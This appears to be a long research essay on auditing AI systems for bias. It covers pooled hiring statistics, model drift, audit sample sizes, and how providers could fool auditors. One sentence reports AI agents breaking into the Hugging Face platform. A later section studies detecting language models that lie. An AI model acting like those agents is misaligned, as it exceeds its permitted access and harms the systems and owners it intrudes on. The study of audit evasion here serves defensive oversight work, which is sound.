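The clearest evidence that a system can pass a test and still treat groups unequally comes from older technology. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million real job applications from December 2018 to December 2022, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants played online games intended to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database, then used the model to label applicants "recommend" or "do not recommend". Employers typically rejected applicants labelled "do not recommend".

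The system gave only yes-or-no outputs and generated no text. Bias audits were designed for this kind of system. The vendor said it tried to debias every model, and a study it funded found that seven of the vendor's models were trained with constraints against adverse impact.

Pooled across all positions, the recommendation rates were 58.3% for white applicants, 56.8% for Hispanic applicants, 53.3% for Asian applicants and 52.5% for Black applicants. The lowest ratio, 52.5 ÷ 58.3, is 90%, above the 80% threshold of the four-fifths rule. The vendor's researchers had reached the same conclusion in an earlier analysis.

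Bommasani and colleagues then checked each position separately, as the federal guidelines intend. They found adverse impact, meaning a ratio below 80% that was also statistically significant, against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and against Asian applicants in 5.3%. The positions with adverse impact against Black applicants received 25.87% of all applications from Black people, and those with adverse impact against Asian applicants received 14.74% of all applications from Asian people. If both groups had been recommended at the rate of the most-selected group, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have been recommended.

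An example with two jobs shows how pooling can hide this. Suppose 100 people from each group apply for each job.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 40% | 60% | 67% |
| Job 2 | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Both jobs pooled | 40% | 40% | 100% |

Job 1 fails the four-fifths rule for group A, and job 2 fails it for group B. Both gaps are too large to attribute to chance, but they cancel exactly when the results for the two jobs are pooled. Group B's success in job 1 does not help the 80 people from group B who did not get job 2.

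Pooling results across jobs can also make fair selection look unfair. Suppose one job has an acceptance rate of 80% for both groups and another has a rate of 20% for both. If 80 of group A's 100 applicants apply for the first job and 20 for the second, while group B's 100 applicants do the reverse, the pooled acceptance rates are 68% for group A and 32% for group B.

Grouping the positions in the pymetrics data by type of work did not reveal the problem. In computing and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 81%, which just passes, but about one position in six had adverse impact. Checking hundreds of positions will flag some by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues used a statistical correction to limit false alarms. Without the correction, 17.6% of positions would have shown adverse impact against Black applicants.

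The study can't show that the employers broke the law. The researchers did not know how well the rejected applicants would have done the jobs, or whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well. They also had no record of race for about 60% of applicants, and they left out positions with too few applicants who had stated their race.

Checking each position separately still misses when the same people are rejected repeatedly. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If rejections had been independent, at the average rate of 42% per position, the figure would have been about 3%. Applicants could take the tests only once every 330 days, so several models scored the same performance. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues examined an experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies.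 Rejections in that experiment were about as concentrated as independent decisions would produce.

The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 of the applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant earned at least 52 recommendations, but people who applied to jobs related to those they had chosen would have needed about 25 applications to be nearly certain of one recommendation, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Decisions could be correlated in the same way when different vendors build their screening tools on one language model, since models that share components can share mistakes. An audit of a single employer would not detect this correlation.

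### What would make a test predictive?

A test is more likely to predict fair treatment if it measures the outcome that matters under the conditions in which the system will be used. For the résumé summaries, the outcome is who gets an interview. An employer could randomly vary the names on otherwise identical résumés, have the system summarize them, give the summaries to its own hiring managers, and compare their decisions. The summaries should come from the deployed system, with the settings the managers will use. For chatbots, Lum and colleagues suggest drawing prompts from collections of real conversations.

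D-hacking would be harder if the company wrote down the prompts, scoring method and pass mark before seeing any results, then published every test it ran. Zollo and colleagues also recommend combining several red-team methods, because their full set of seven gave a clearer picture than any single method.

These steps make prediction plausible, but only follow-up can show whether it works. To validate a general benchmark, researchers need to score many systems and then measure the gaps that appear in use. They would need about 30 systems for a good chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.5, roughly four times as many as Lum and colleagues had.

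An employer with one system can make a simpler check by comparing the gap in its test with the gap among real applicants, but a single position may draw too few applicants whose race is known to measure the gap precisely. An average position in the pymetrics data drew about 2,400 applications. If these matched the proportions in the full dataset, only about 86 would come from people recorded as Black and 340 from people recorded as white. With selection rates near 50%, the margin of error on the gap would be about 12 percentage points, so the employer could not tell a small gap from a serious one. If every applicant had stated their race, in the same proportions, the margin would fall to about 7.5 points.

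## How long does an audit result stay true?

An employer may need months to collect enough real decisions to check a bias test. By then the provider may have changed or withdrawn the model. New York City nevertheless lets employers rely on one bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested whether an audit of a provider's language model still describes it accurately a year later.

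### One audit, repeated after a year

Each model played a venture capitalist. It read a short startup pitch and decided whether to invest and, if so, how many euros. Within each comparison, only the founder's name, pronouns and university changed. The names signalled a gender and one of six origins. Three of the universities were elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua), and three were non-elite universities in the same countries (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). This made 216 founder profiles. Each model judged every profile 25 times, so one run took 5,400 calls.

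Facchini tested four models in September 2025 and six in September 2026. Five weeks later, in October, six models judged the original pitch again and five new pitches. The study used 248,400 calls to models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic. By the second round, Google and Mistral had retired their original models, and the host Facchini had used for DeepSeek's model had withdrawn it. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its old name.

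In all 16 runs on the original pitch, the model favoured founders from elite universities. In October the preference appeared in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The table gives the results for GPT-4.1. Each figure is the difference between two groups' average amounts, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the amounts vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

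| GPT-4.1's preference for | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite over non-elite universities | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Women over men | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French over White American names | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Roma over White American names | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Kurdish over White American names | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Han Chinese over White American names | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
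| Latinx over White American names | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Chinese over American universities | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British over American universities | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The elite advantage fell from roughly €17,000 to €13,000, and the advantage for women barely changed. In 2025 the model offered all five other origin groups more than White Americans, but a year later the French advantage, which had been the largest, had disappeared.

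The evidence that any one of these effects changed is weaker than it looks. The fall in the elite advantage is unlikely to be due to chance if each call counts as separate evidence, but the calls used only 36 names, and other names might have given a different result. When Facchini adjusted for this and for the number of comparisons, no single change was statistically significant, including the French one. The evidence is stronger for the nine effects taken together, which changed more than chance would explain (p = 0.005). The elite advantage also moved about ten times as far in the year as in the following five weeks.

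### What the replacements did

The models that succeeded the 2025 originals also favoured elite founders, but not always in the same way. DeepSeek's newer model is the clearest example of a difference. The funding rates below are calculated from the overall rates and gaps that Facchini published.

| | DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) | DeepSeek-V4 Pro (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Elite founders funded | 62.3% | 90.7% |
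| Other founders funded | 55.5% | 57.2% |
| Lower rate ÷ higher rate | 89% | 63% |
| Elite advantage in amount, if funded | €30,435 | €9,403 |

If attending an elite university were a sensitive attribute, the old model would pass the four-fifths rule and the new one would fail it. But an auditor who looked only at the amounts offered to funded founders would conclude that the bias had shrunk by more than two thirds.

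The standardised elite advantage more than doubled in Mistral's successor, from 0.23 to 0.51, even though the gap in euros fell from about €24,000 to €20,000. The standardised figure rose because it is the gap divided by the standard deviation of the offers, which fell from €106,000 to €39,000. That figure can mislead on its own, so an auditor comparing two models should also report the raw gap.

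All 16 runs also favoured women, by between 0.07 and 0.54. The preference was stronger in the successor for three of the four pairs, and DeepSeek's rose from 0.19 to 0.54.

### Why the deployer may not notice

Facchini distinguishes two ways a model can change. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model but serves it differently, for example with a new filter, default setting or server configuration. On July 1, 2026, Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 with a new safety filter but the same weights (the model's numerical parameters). According to Facchini, OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that infrastructure changes, which happen a few times a year, can alter a model's output.

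In product drift, a product's name comes to refer to a different model, or to none. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, and eight weeks later began sending all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. In Facchini's audit, the elite advantage was 0.41 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 0.61 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that the name "deepseek-chat" had referred to ten documented releases in 19 months.

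A deployer sends a request to a name and gets text back, so neither kind of change need be visible. Providers announce replacements on their websites, and OpenAI also emails customers who use a model it is retiring, but changes to filters or infrastructure may go unannounced. (Facchini infers from the documents that a redirected reply doesn't reveal the switch. The October test requested Gemini 3.8 Flash by its own name, so it couldn't check this.)

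Audit results can change even when the name of the model that answered stays the same. Facchini (2026) recorded that name, and it always matched the one requested. Yet Claude Fable 5.1's elite advantage nearly doubled within five weeks, from about €37,000 to €71,000. With only one repeat, Facchini couldn't determine whether Anthropic had changed something or the model varies that much from run to run. If the model does vary that much, a single audit was unreliable even on the day it was run.

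### How much warning providers give

Facchini compared the providers' promises of notice with what they did.

| Company | Minimum notice in its documentation | Notice given for an audited model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months (GPT-4.1) |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months (the 2024 Mistral Large) |
| Google | None for stable models | 3.5 months (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement yet |
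| Together AI, DeepSeek's host | 2 to 3 weeks | Not established |

These minimums apply to generally available models. All are shorter than a year, and in both cases where Facchini could compare a promise with practice, the company gave half the promised notice. No contract that Facchini examined guaranteed a stable model or advance warning of changes. The promises appear in documentation, which a provider can edit.

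The record on notice is better than those two cases suggest. OpenAI gave the full six months for both GPT-5 and o3, according to its list of retirements. Its policy allows less when safety or compliance requires it, though Facchini found no stated reason for the shorter notice given for GPT-4.1. Google, by contrast, announced the Gemini 3.7 Flash redirect in its changelog on the day it took effect.

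### Does the direction of a bias last?

Facchini concludes that a whole class of models can share a bias that outlasts any one of them, but a measurement of that bias describes one model on one date. Language models learn from similar data, which may contain the same preference for an elite education that human investors have shown. A regulator could therefore be right about the direction of a bias but rely on an outdated figure for its size.

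The 16 runs are limited evidence that audit results persist. Facchini deliberately chose an effect that was large and present in every model, and therefore likely to persist. The effect also concerns education, which is not normally a sensitive attribute, and was tested in a single task. Only GPT-4.1 could be tested under the same name a year apart. Three of the four comparisons with successors cannot separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of a year passing, although this matters little to a deployer who only wants to know whether the old audit applies to the new model.

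Facchini also developed the theory after collecting the first two rounds of data, so those rounds are a weak test of it. The names came from a language model, and nobody checked how people perceive them. The study has one named author. One person coded the providers' documents with a language model's help, so there is no second person's coding to compare with theirs.

Evidence on race and gender suggests that the direction of bias can change too. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to call back job applicants whose profiles differed only in their names. The race test used 24,024 pairs of profiles per model. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, called back applicants with typically white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white applicants, and nine significantly favoured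 Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also the only model that significantly favoured men, while most of the later models favoured women.

The evidence for the starting point of this reversal comes from one model, but the two studies are compatible. The oldest model in Facchini's study dates from November 2024, after the change that Gao and colleagues describe. Developers also work to reduce race and gender bias in training, and probably pay less attention to whether a model favors Harvard. A bias that nobody tries to correct may last longer, though neither study tests this explanation.

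Bias does not steadily decline either. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) compared characters invented by five generations of OpenAI models and found that bias often rebounded in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety on three generations each of four families of small, downloadable models. Scores changed by an average of 8 points from one generation to the next, compared with about 2 expected from sampling error under a simple model of chance. Nearly half of the changes were for the worse. On questions adapted from the bias benchmark BBQ, Qwen's share of correct answers rose from 41% to 65%, then fell to 43%.

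### Keeping an audit current

As one remedy, Facchini proposes that providers state in every response which version produced it, so that an employer could match each decision to an audit. The label would have to cover filters and settings as well as the model, because version drift leaves the model's name unchanged. Abraham and Bucknall point to a similar system at the hosting company Replicate, which identifies each deployment by a content hash, a code calculated from the deployed files that changes if they do. An auditor who notes the hash can later request the same version. None of the nine model providers they examined offered an equivalent.

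Re-auditing when a model changes, instead of on a fixed date, is the best supported of the remedies, and version records would make it easier. A yearly audit would have missed Google's switch, and it may waste money when the model hasn't changed. Fan and colleagues recommend new measurements for each materially new release, and their data do not support any particular interval.

Detecting unannounced changes requires monitoring, which can cost very little. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 model services every hour and compared the probabilities the models gave to possible next tokens. At GPT-4.1's prices, this would cost about 14 cents a year for one service. In more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes. The hosting company Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2 per service per year. If changes arrive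 at random at that rate, a service has about one chance in nine of going a year without one. They found no changes among OpenAI's 19 services.

Many services don't reveal these probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore look for prompts where two candidates for the first token are almost equally likely, so that even a slight change to the model can change which one appears. They tried this on 131 services using only the returned text.

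Neither alarm measures bias, and the first can detect a single step of extra training, so it would often go off for harmless changes. An auditor could sensibly respond to an alarm with a short bias test, and run a full audit only if the gap had changed by more than it normally varies between runs. The auditor has to know that normal range in advance. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), which found no disparity in the open-weight models it audited, recommends reporting this range as a "noise floor", along with the smallest gap the test could detect.

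Abraham and Bucknall would require a full re-evaluation after a large shift in capabilities or refusals, updated documentation when answers to a fixed set of prompts drift, and disclosure when a component such as a filter or system prompt changes. They warn that providers could keep answers to the fixed prompts stable while other answers drifted. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) gives the deployer control through software that blocks an update until it passes set tests. This works when the deployer decides when to switch versions, but it can't undo a change the provider has already made or keep a retired model running. OpenAI says it may sell some customers continued access to retired models.

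Facchini also suggests auditing several models at once, so that the evidence is still useful if one of them is no longer available. If every provider's model favoured elite founders, a fund would have good reason to expect the same from the next model it uses. Such an audit is much less useful for clearing a new model, because the elite advantage ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 across the runs, and DeepSeek's two models would have fallen on opposite sides of the four-fifths threshold.

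The most direct solution is for the deployer to run an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on its own computers. Renting such a model from a hosting company is not enough, since Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Hosts may compress a model to save money, and compression can alter measured bias. A deployer with its own copy decides when anything changes, but it also has to maintain the system and go without the improvements in newer models. Even if the model never changes, the audit stays current only while the applicants stay similar, because the same rule can treat two groups equally in one population and very unequally in another.

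## Can an outsider audit a provider that might not answer honestly?

Like most outside auditors, a deployer that rents its model has only black-box access, and it has to trust that the provider gives it the same outputs as everyone else. If the provider is honest, the main problem is collecting enough outputs.

### Sample size with an honest provider

Suppose an auditor sends n randomly chosen cases from each of two groups, and the system approves shares p and q of them. The 95% margin of error on the fairness gap is

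1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n).

When both rates are near 50%, this simplifies to 1.96 × √(0.5/n). It equals 0.03 when n = 0.5 × (1.96/0.03)², or about 2,100 queries per group.

| Margin of error | Queries per group, rates near 50% | Queries per group, rates near 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 770 | 280 |
| 3 points | 2,100 | 770 |
| 1 point | 19,200 | 6,900 |

The size of the population hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. If the true gap were 3 points, an audit with a 3-point margin of error would find it statistically significant only about half the time. For an 80% chance, the auditor would need about 4,400 queries per group.

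An auditor can reduce the number of queries by choosing them carefully. In *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026), the auditor starts with a pool of about 50,000 texts whose correct labels are already known. The auditor sends a few of them to the provider's model and trains two small models to reproduce the scores it returns. One is trained to produce the largest fairness gap consistent with those scores, and the other the smallest. The auditor then sends the texts on which the two models disagree most and repeats the process, which narrows the range of plausible gaps.

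The gap here is a difference in ranking accuracy, or how often the model scores a true case above a false one. The table compares the method with random sampling that draws fixed shares from each group.

| Model tested | Queries for an error of 0.02 | Queries for an error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier, deliberately biased | 144 instead of 5,956 | 80 instead of 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing occupations from biographies | 340 instead of 1,748 | 148 instead of 212 |

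The last cell means little because GPT-4.1-mini's true gap was between 0.02 and 0.045, so an auditor who guessed zero without sending any queries would also have been within 0.05. The fivefold saving at 0.02 is more useful, but the researchers knew when the error had fallen that far only because they had the model's scores for the whole pool. A real auditor would have to rely on the width of the range, and for GPT-4.1-mini Hartmann and colleagues treat that range as a rough guide rather than a guarantee. The method also needs repeated training on a graphics processor, which may cost more than the queries it saves.

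### Checking every combination of groups

An audit that checks race and sex separately can miss unfairness to groups defined by both. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a system that accepts only Black men and white women, in a population with equal numbers of each combination of race and sex.

| Acceptance rate | Black | White | All |
|---|---|---|---|
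| Men | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Women | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Demographic parity holds exactly for race and for sex, yet the system rejects every Black woman and every white man.

An auditor who checks every combination of 20 yes-or-no characteristics has more than a million groups to check. The amount of data needed is not the main obstacle, because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, the sample has to grow only in proportion to the number of characteristics, not the number of combinations. Part of the reason is that their standard multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population. A group that makes up 2% of applicants, with an acceptance rate 40 points below average, scores 0.008, the same as a group that makes up half of applicants and has a gap of 1.6 points. An auditor who wants to measure the small group's gap on its own needs far more data. Measuring it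 to within 3 points could take more than 50,000 randomly chosen people, unless the auditor can seek out the group's members.

Computation is the harder problem. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding an unfairly treated subgroup is equivalent to a known machine learning problem called weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that predicts labels somewhat better than guessing, without assuming that any rule predicts them well. If a rule based only on sensitive attributes predicts whom the system accepts, the system must be treating the people that rule picks out differently, and the reverse is also true. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast method can solve this learning problem for every population, so none can find the unfair subgroup in every population, even when the rules are as simple as "Black and female and over 40".

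That is a worst-case result, so it does not rule out methods that usually work. Kearns and colleagues used ordinary regression to search for unfair subgroups in a dataset on crime in American communities, with groups defined by weighted combinations of 18 attributes. If such a search finds a badly treated group, the auditor can check the finding directly, but if it finds none, one may still exist. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves that even when the auditor chooses queries adaptively and the provider is honest, the number of queries must grow with the complexity of the comparisons the auditor wants to make.

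### A provider that changes its model after the audit

A provider can answer every audit question truthfully and then switch to a less fair model. In *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022), Yan and Zhang proposed a guarantee against this called manipulation-proofness. They assume that the provider must stand by its recorded answers, since the auditor could send the same queries again. The audit is manipulation-proof to within ε if the fairness gaps of any two models that would give those answers differ by less than ε.

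This is achievable when the auditor knows that the provider uses a simple kind of model. If the system were a formula with three numbers in it, a few well-chosen answers could determine the rest. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, asked what happens when the model is more flexible. Their main theorem covers a yes-or-no system, two groups and a finite list of possible inputs, and it lets the provider's model be any function from inputs to answers. Let a and b be the shares of the two groups' cases that the auditor has queried. Then the largest possible difference between the fairness gaps of two models that both match the recorded answers is

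2 − (a + b).

The maximum is 2 because a gap can range from −1, when the system accepts only one group, to +1, when it accepts only the other. Suppose each group has 100,000 people and the auditor measures a gap of zero.

| People queried in each group | Largest difference between matching models | Gap the provider could switch to |
|---|---|---|
| 2,100 | 1.958 | up to 97.9 points either way |
| 50,000 | 1 | up to 50 points either way |
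| 97,000 | 0.06 | up to 3 points either way |

So an auditor can measure an honest provider's gap to within 3 points with 2,100 queries per group, but needs 97,000 to guarantee the same margin against a later switch.

The proof divides each group into people the auditor has queried and people it has not. The recorded answers fix the queried people's contribution to the gap. The unqueried people's contribution is largest when the new model accepts all of them in one group and rejects all of them in the other, and smallest when the model does the reverse. Both models exist because any function is allowed. The difference between their gaps is the sum of the two groups' unqueried shares, which is the formula. It depends only on how much of each group is unqueried, not on which people were queried or what the answers were, so no query strategy can beat random sampling with the same number from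 each group.

The theorem is about the models a provider could switch to, so it doesn't contradict the savings that Hartmann and colleagues measured. They estimated the gap of a model that stayed the same, and real models tend to give similar answers about similar texts.

Its worst case also makes no business sense, because a lender that accepted all unaudited applicants from one group and none from the other would soon lose money. Godinot and colleagues therefore try to extend the result to models that can fit any answers on a limited audit set and still closely follow a chosen pattern elsewhere. The extension is weaker than they suggest, because it gives only a lower bound on the possible change. When the auditor queries the same share of each group, that bound is zero or negative and so rules nothing out. The intuition still seems right, because a model this flexible could come close to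 the worst case.

Their experiments are more informative about ordinary models. They tried 500 configurations of four kinds of model, from linear formulas to boosted decision trees, on three datasets of 395 to 22,268 people, and let the auditor query 10% of each dataset. The more easily a model could fit random labels, the more its gap could change after the audit, and on two datasets the possible change came close to the maximum of 2. On the two larger datasets, the configurations that predicted best were also easy to audit, so an honest provider would probably choose one of those. But a provider that wanted to be hard to audit could usually pick another configuration and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

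None of these were language models, but the theorem also applies to language models that make yes-or-no decisions. Godinot and colleagues note that an auditor who doesn't know what kind of model the provider uses, as is usual with a proprietary system, has to allow for every possible function.

Random sampling still accurately estimates the gap of the model that answered. But the auditor can't get a lasting certificate, and audit results go out of date even when the provider is perfectly honest. A fresh random sample after a change would measure the new gap just as well, provided that the auditor gets the same answers as everybody else.

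### A provider that treats the auditor differently

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) cites two discrepancies involving Meta. Scientists found inconsistencies in data the company had supplied for research, and critics found that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had behaved differently before and during a study. Neither proves that Meta intended to deceive anyone, but both show that an auditor can end up studying something other than the normal service.

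One proposed defence against dishonest answers is to check them against cases whose correct outcome the auditor already knows. To hide a 20-point gap between two groups of equal size, a provider has to change at least a tenth of its answers. Many of the changed answers will be wrong, so the system will look suspiciously inaccurate.

This works only if the labelled cases stay secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a provider who knows what the auditor considers plausible can always find answers that look both plausible and fair. Secrecy isn't enough, because honest providers' models also make mistakes. In these experiments, they were wrong about 10% to 20% of the time. An auditor has to tolerate that many errors, so a dishonest provider can pass off some manipulated answers as ordinary mistakes.

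The researchers tested the idea on American census data and photographs of celebrities. Providers could conceal gaps of 10 to 20 points, often all of the original unfairness. With up to 5,000 labelled cases, the auditor could reduce the concealable gap to zero in only one of the four set-ups, recognising whether someone was smiling. That task is easy, so honest models rarely get it wrong and the auditor can be strict. Predicting who will repay a loan is presumably much harder, so the check would be weaker for the kind of task regulators most want to audit.

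*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) proposes hiding which questions the auditor checks. The provider prepares answers to a large set of candidate queries, and a cryptographic technique called private information retrieval lets the auditor read a random selection without revealing which ones. To be confident of passing, the provider must be fair across the whole set. Cheating therefore takes more effort and is easier to detect, but the method requires the provider's cooperation and doesn't by itself establish that customers use the same system that prepared the answers.

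### Would more access help?

Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators should get more than black-box access. Companies resist this, citing trade secrets and privacy. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) gives a recent example of how limited outside access can be. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only external investigation. They were restricted to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

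Goyal and colleagues tested how much access helps an auditor by varying how much of the model's workings the auditor could see, how many queries it could send, and how much computing power it had. The auditor was a small neural network trained for the job, and they used its number of parameters as the measure of computing power.

The first task was to estimate a demographic parity gap. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data with five input features, then measured the average error of the auditor's estimates.

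| Change in the auditor's resources | Fall in average error |
|---|---|
| From 4 queries to 100 (auditors of 10,000 parameters or more) | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| From 500 parameters to 200,000 | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| From final answers only to all internal layers | 0.01 to 0.03 |

It makes sense that access mattered least, since the gap is defined by the outputs. The experiment also allowed unusually few queries. With 100 queries, 50 per group, a comparison of yes-or-no answers has a margin of error of about 20 points when rates are near 50%. An auditor who can send 2,100 queries per group doesn't need a trained network to estimate the gap, so the finding about computing power may not apply to ordinary audits.

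The second task, which used another 1,500 small classifiers, was to spot manipulated answers, in which the developer reported the model's response to a different input. Performance is measured as the chance that the auditor rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.50 is guessing. With only the final yes-or-no answers, the auditor stayed at about 0.50 however many queries or parameters it had. Seeing the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, the last internal layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05.

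Nothing else helped without access, and even the combined gains brought the average to only about 0.69, which is far from reliable detection. The auditor also had genuine internal data. Goyal and colleagues argue that several layers are harder to fake than one answer. That is plausible, but a provider willing to falsify answers might try to falsify the rest.

Their third task did use four language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, but it concerned lies told by the model, not by its provider. An auditor with 100 transcripts and one internal layer scored 0.92, slightly more than one with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers (0.90). With both, the score was 0.98. On kinds of lie that the auditor had not trained on, the average score fell to 0.67, even with the most data and full access. A detector that works in the laboratory could therefore miss a form of dishonesty that nobody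 anticipated.

### Pooling queries

A single auditor may not have enough realistic cases. A hospital has patient records and an employer has applications, but neither can share them with a competitor. *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) studies auditors who work together across several audits. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to groups in which some members may be lying to help the provider.

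Each auditor queries the model with its own cases and shares four counts, which are the number of cases and the number of positive answers for each of the two groups. Adding up these counts gives the same gap between the groups that one auditor with all the cases would find. Averaging the auditors' separate gaps can give a very different result because their cases differ so much. When the researchers divided comments very unevenly among 20 auditors, many measured a gap in the wrong direction.

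The models were Qwen2.5-7B, which sorted online comments into toxic and not toxic, and Llama-3.1-8B, which guessed occupations from biographies. Qwen flagged 43.6% of comments mentioning Muslims and 20.8% of those mentioning Christians. (Some of that difference could reflect how many of the comments were in fact toxic.)

False counts from a few dishonest auditors can ruin the total, so the method gives less weight to any auditor whose reports are inconsistent with its own earlier ones. In tests with Llama, 20 honest auditors worked alongside 1 to 19 dishonest ones. This weighting cut the share of audits in which the group declared an unfair model fair from 97% to 3%, and reduced the average error in the gap from 0.158 to 0.034. The hardest case was a model with a gap of 6.3 points, just over the 5-point limit for passing, which still passed in 20% of audits when 19 auditors were dishonest.

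These results depend on the dishonest auditors behaving as the researchers expected and not coordinating. Biswas and colleagues also assume that the provider treats audit queries like any other traffic, so their method protects against dishonest auditors but not against a provider that recognises an honest auditor's queries and treats them differently.

### What works on language models now

Random sampling, the query-saving method and pooling all work on language models today, at least when the model sorts or scores cases. Auditing stories and summaries also requires a scorer, and more queries won't correct the scorer's errors. Nobody has yet shown that the checks against a dishonest provider work on a language model. The labelled-data check could probably be adapted to tasks with known answers, such as guessing an occupation, but a story has no correct version to compare with. Nobody has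 tested whether access to a language model's internal layers would expose falsified audit answers either.

For now, the most practical protection is to make audit queries hard to recognise. Biswas and colleagues argue that queries drawn from private records look like normal use. This is plausible for a hospital sending patient notes through its usual account, but less so for a regulator, because current practice requires regulators to notify a platform before auditing it, according to Garcia Bourrée and colleagues. Published benchmark questions are also easy to recognise.

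An auditor with the legal right to do so could send a new random sample through ordinary customer accounts each month, at unpredictable times. With 2,100 cases per group, this would take about 50,000 queries a year for one task and one pair of groups. The results would show what customers were getting on those dates, and a provider that didn't know the dates would risk detection whenever it treated the groups unfairly.

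## What can an audit of one specific use establish?

An auditor who samples one task for one pair of groups cannot judge the model as a whole, but regains most of the conditions that made the old hiring audit work. If an employer rents a language model to read applications for one job and answer "interview" or "reject", the auditor knows the task, the applicants and the favourable answer. The auditor can also specify the system being tested (one model version with one prompt, one temperature and one set of filters) and the harm, which is losing an interview because of race or sex. Even Anthis and colleagues consider this kind of evaluation feasible.

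The provider can still change the model, so the audit result needs to include the date of testing. The employer also doesn't know which rejected applicants would have done the job well, so the auditor can't check equalized odds or calibration. A paired-prompt test doesn't require that information, because the two versions of an application are written to describe equally qualified people.

### One audit from start to finish

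The auditor takes 1,000 past applications and makes two copies of each, one with a typically white name and one with a typically Black name. Names are the usual cue partly because models such as GPT-4 often refuse to answer when a prompt states race or gender outright, as *What's in a Name?* (2024) points out. The auditor draws the names from a long list, sends each copy as a separate request, and gets these answers:

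| | Black name: interview | Black name: reject |
|---|---|---|
| White name: interview | 500 | 70 |
| White name: reject | 40 | 390 |

The white-named copies got 570 interviews and the Black-named copies 540, a gap of 3.0 percentage points. The gap comes entirely from the 110 pairs that got different answers. If b is 70, c is 40 and n is 1,000, then

gap = (b − c)/n = 0.030

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n = √109.1/1,000 = 0.0104.

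The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 1.0 to 5.0 points, which is 1.96 standard errors on either side. McNemar's test, the standard significance test for such data, treats each of the 110 split pairs as a fair coin flip. Under that assumption, a result at least as uneven as 70 to 40 would occur about 0.6% of the time.

Pairing makes 1,000 applications enough. If the auditor had put white names on 1,000 applications and Black names on a different 1,000, and had found the same rates of 57% and 54%, the margin of error on the gap would have been 4.4 points instead of 2.0, and the 3-point gap could easily have been due to chance.

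The result shows that changing the name changed this system's decisions, with a net loss of about 30 interviews per 1,000 applications for Black-named applicants. It doesn't identify 70 victims of bias, because if the model draws its answers at random, some pairs would have received different decisions even with identical names. That noise is equally likely to favor either name, so it widens the confidence interval without shifting the gap. The auditor can measure it by sending some applications twice unchanged.

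The result also doesn't show whether the model picks good candidates, whether it treats older applicants fairly, or how it would behave for another job. It doesn't predict the employer's actual selection rates, because real applicants differ in more than their names. The gap is too small to fail the four-fifths rule, since 54 ÷ 57 is about 95%, above the 80% threshold. An average over all 1,000 pairs can also hide opposite gaps in different kinds of application, as pooling did with the pymetrics jobs.

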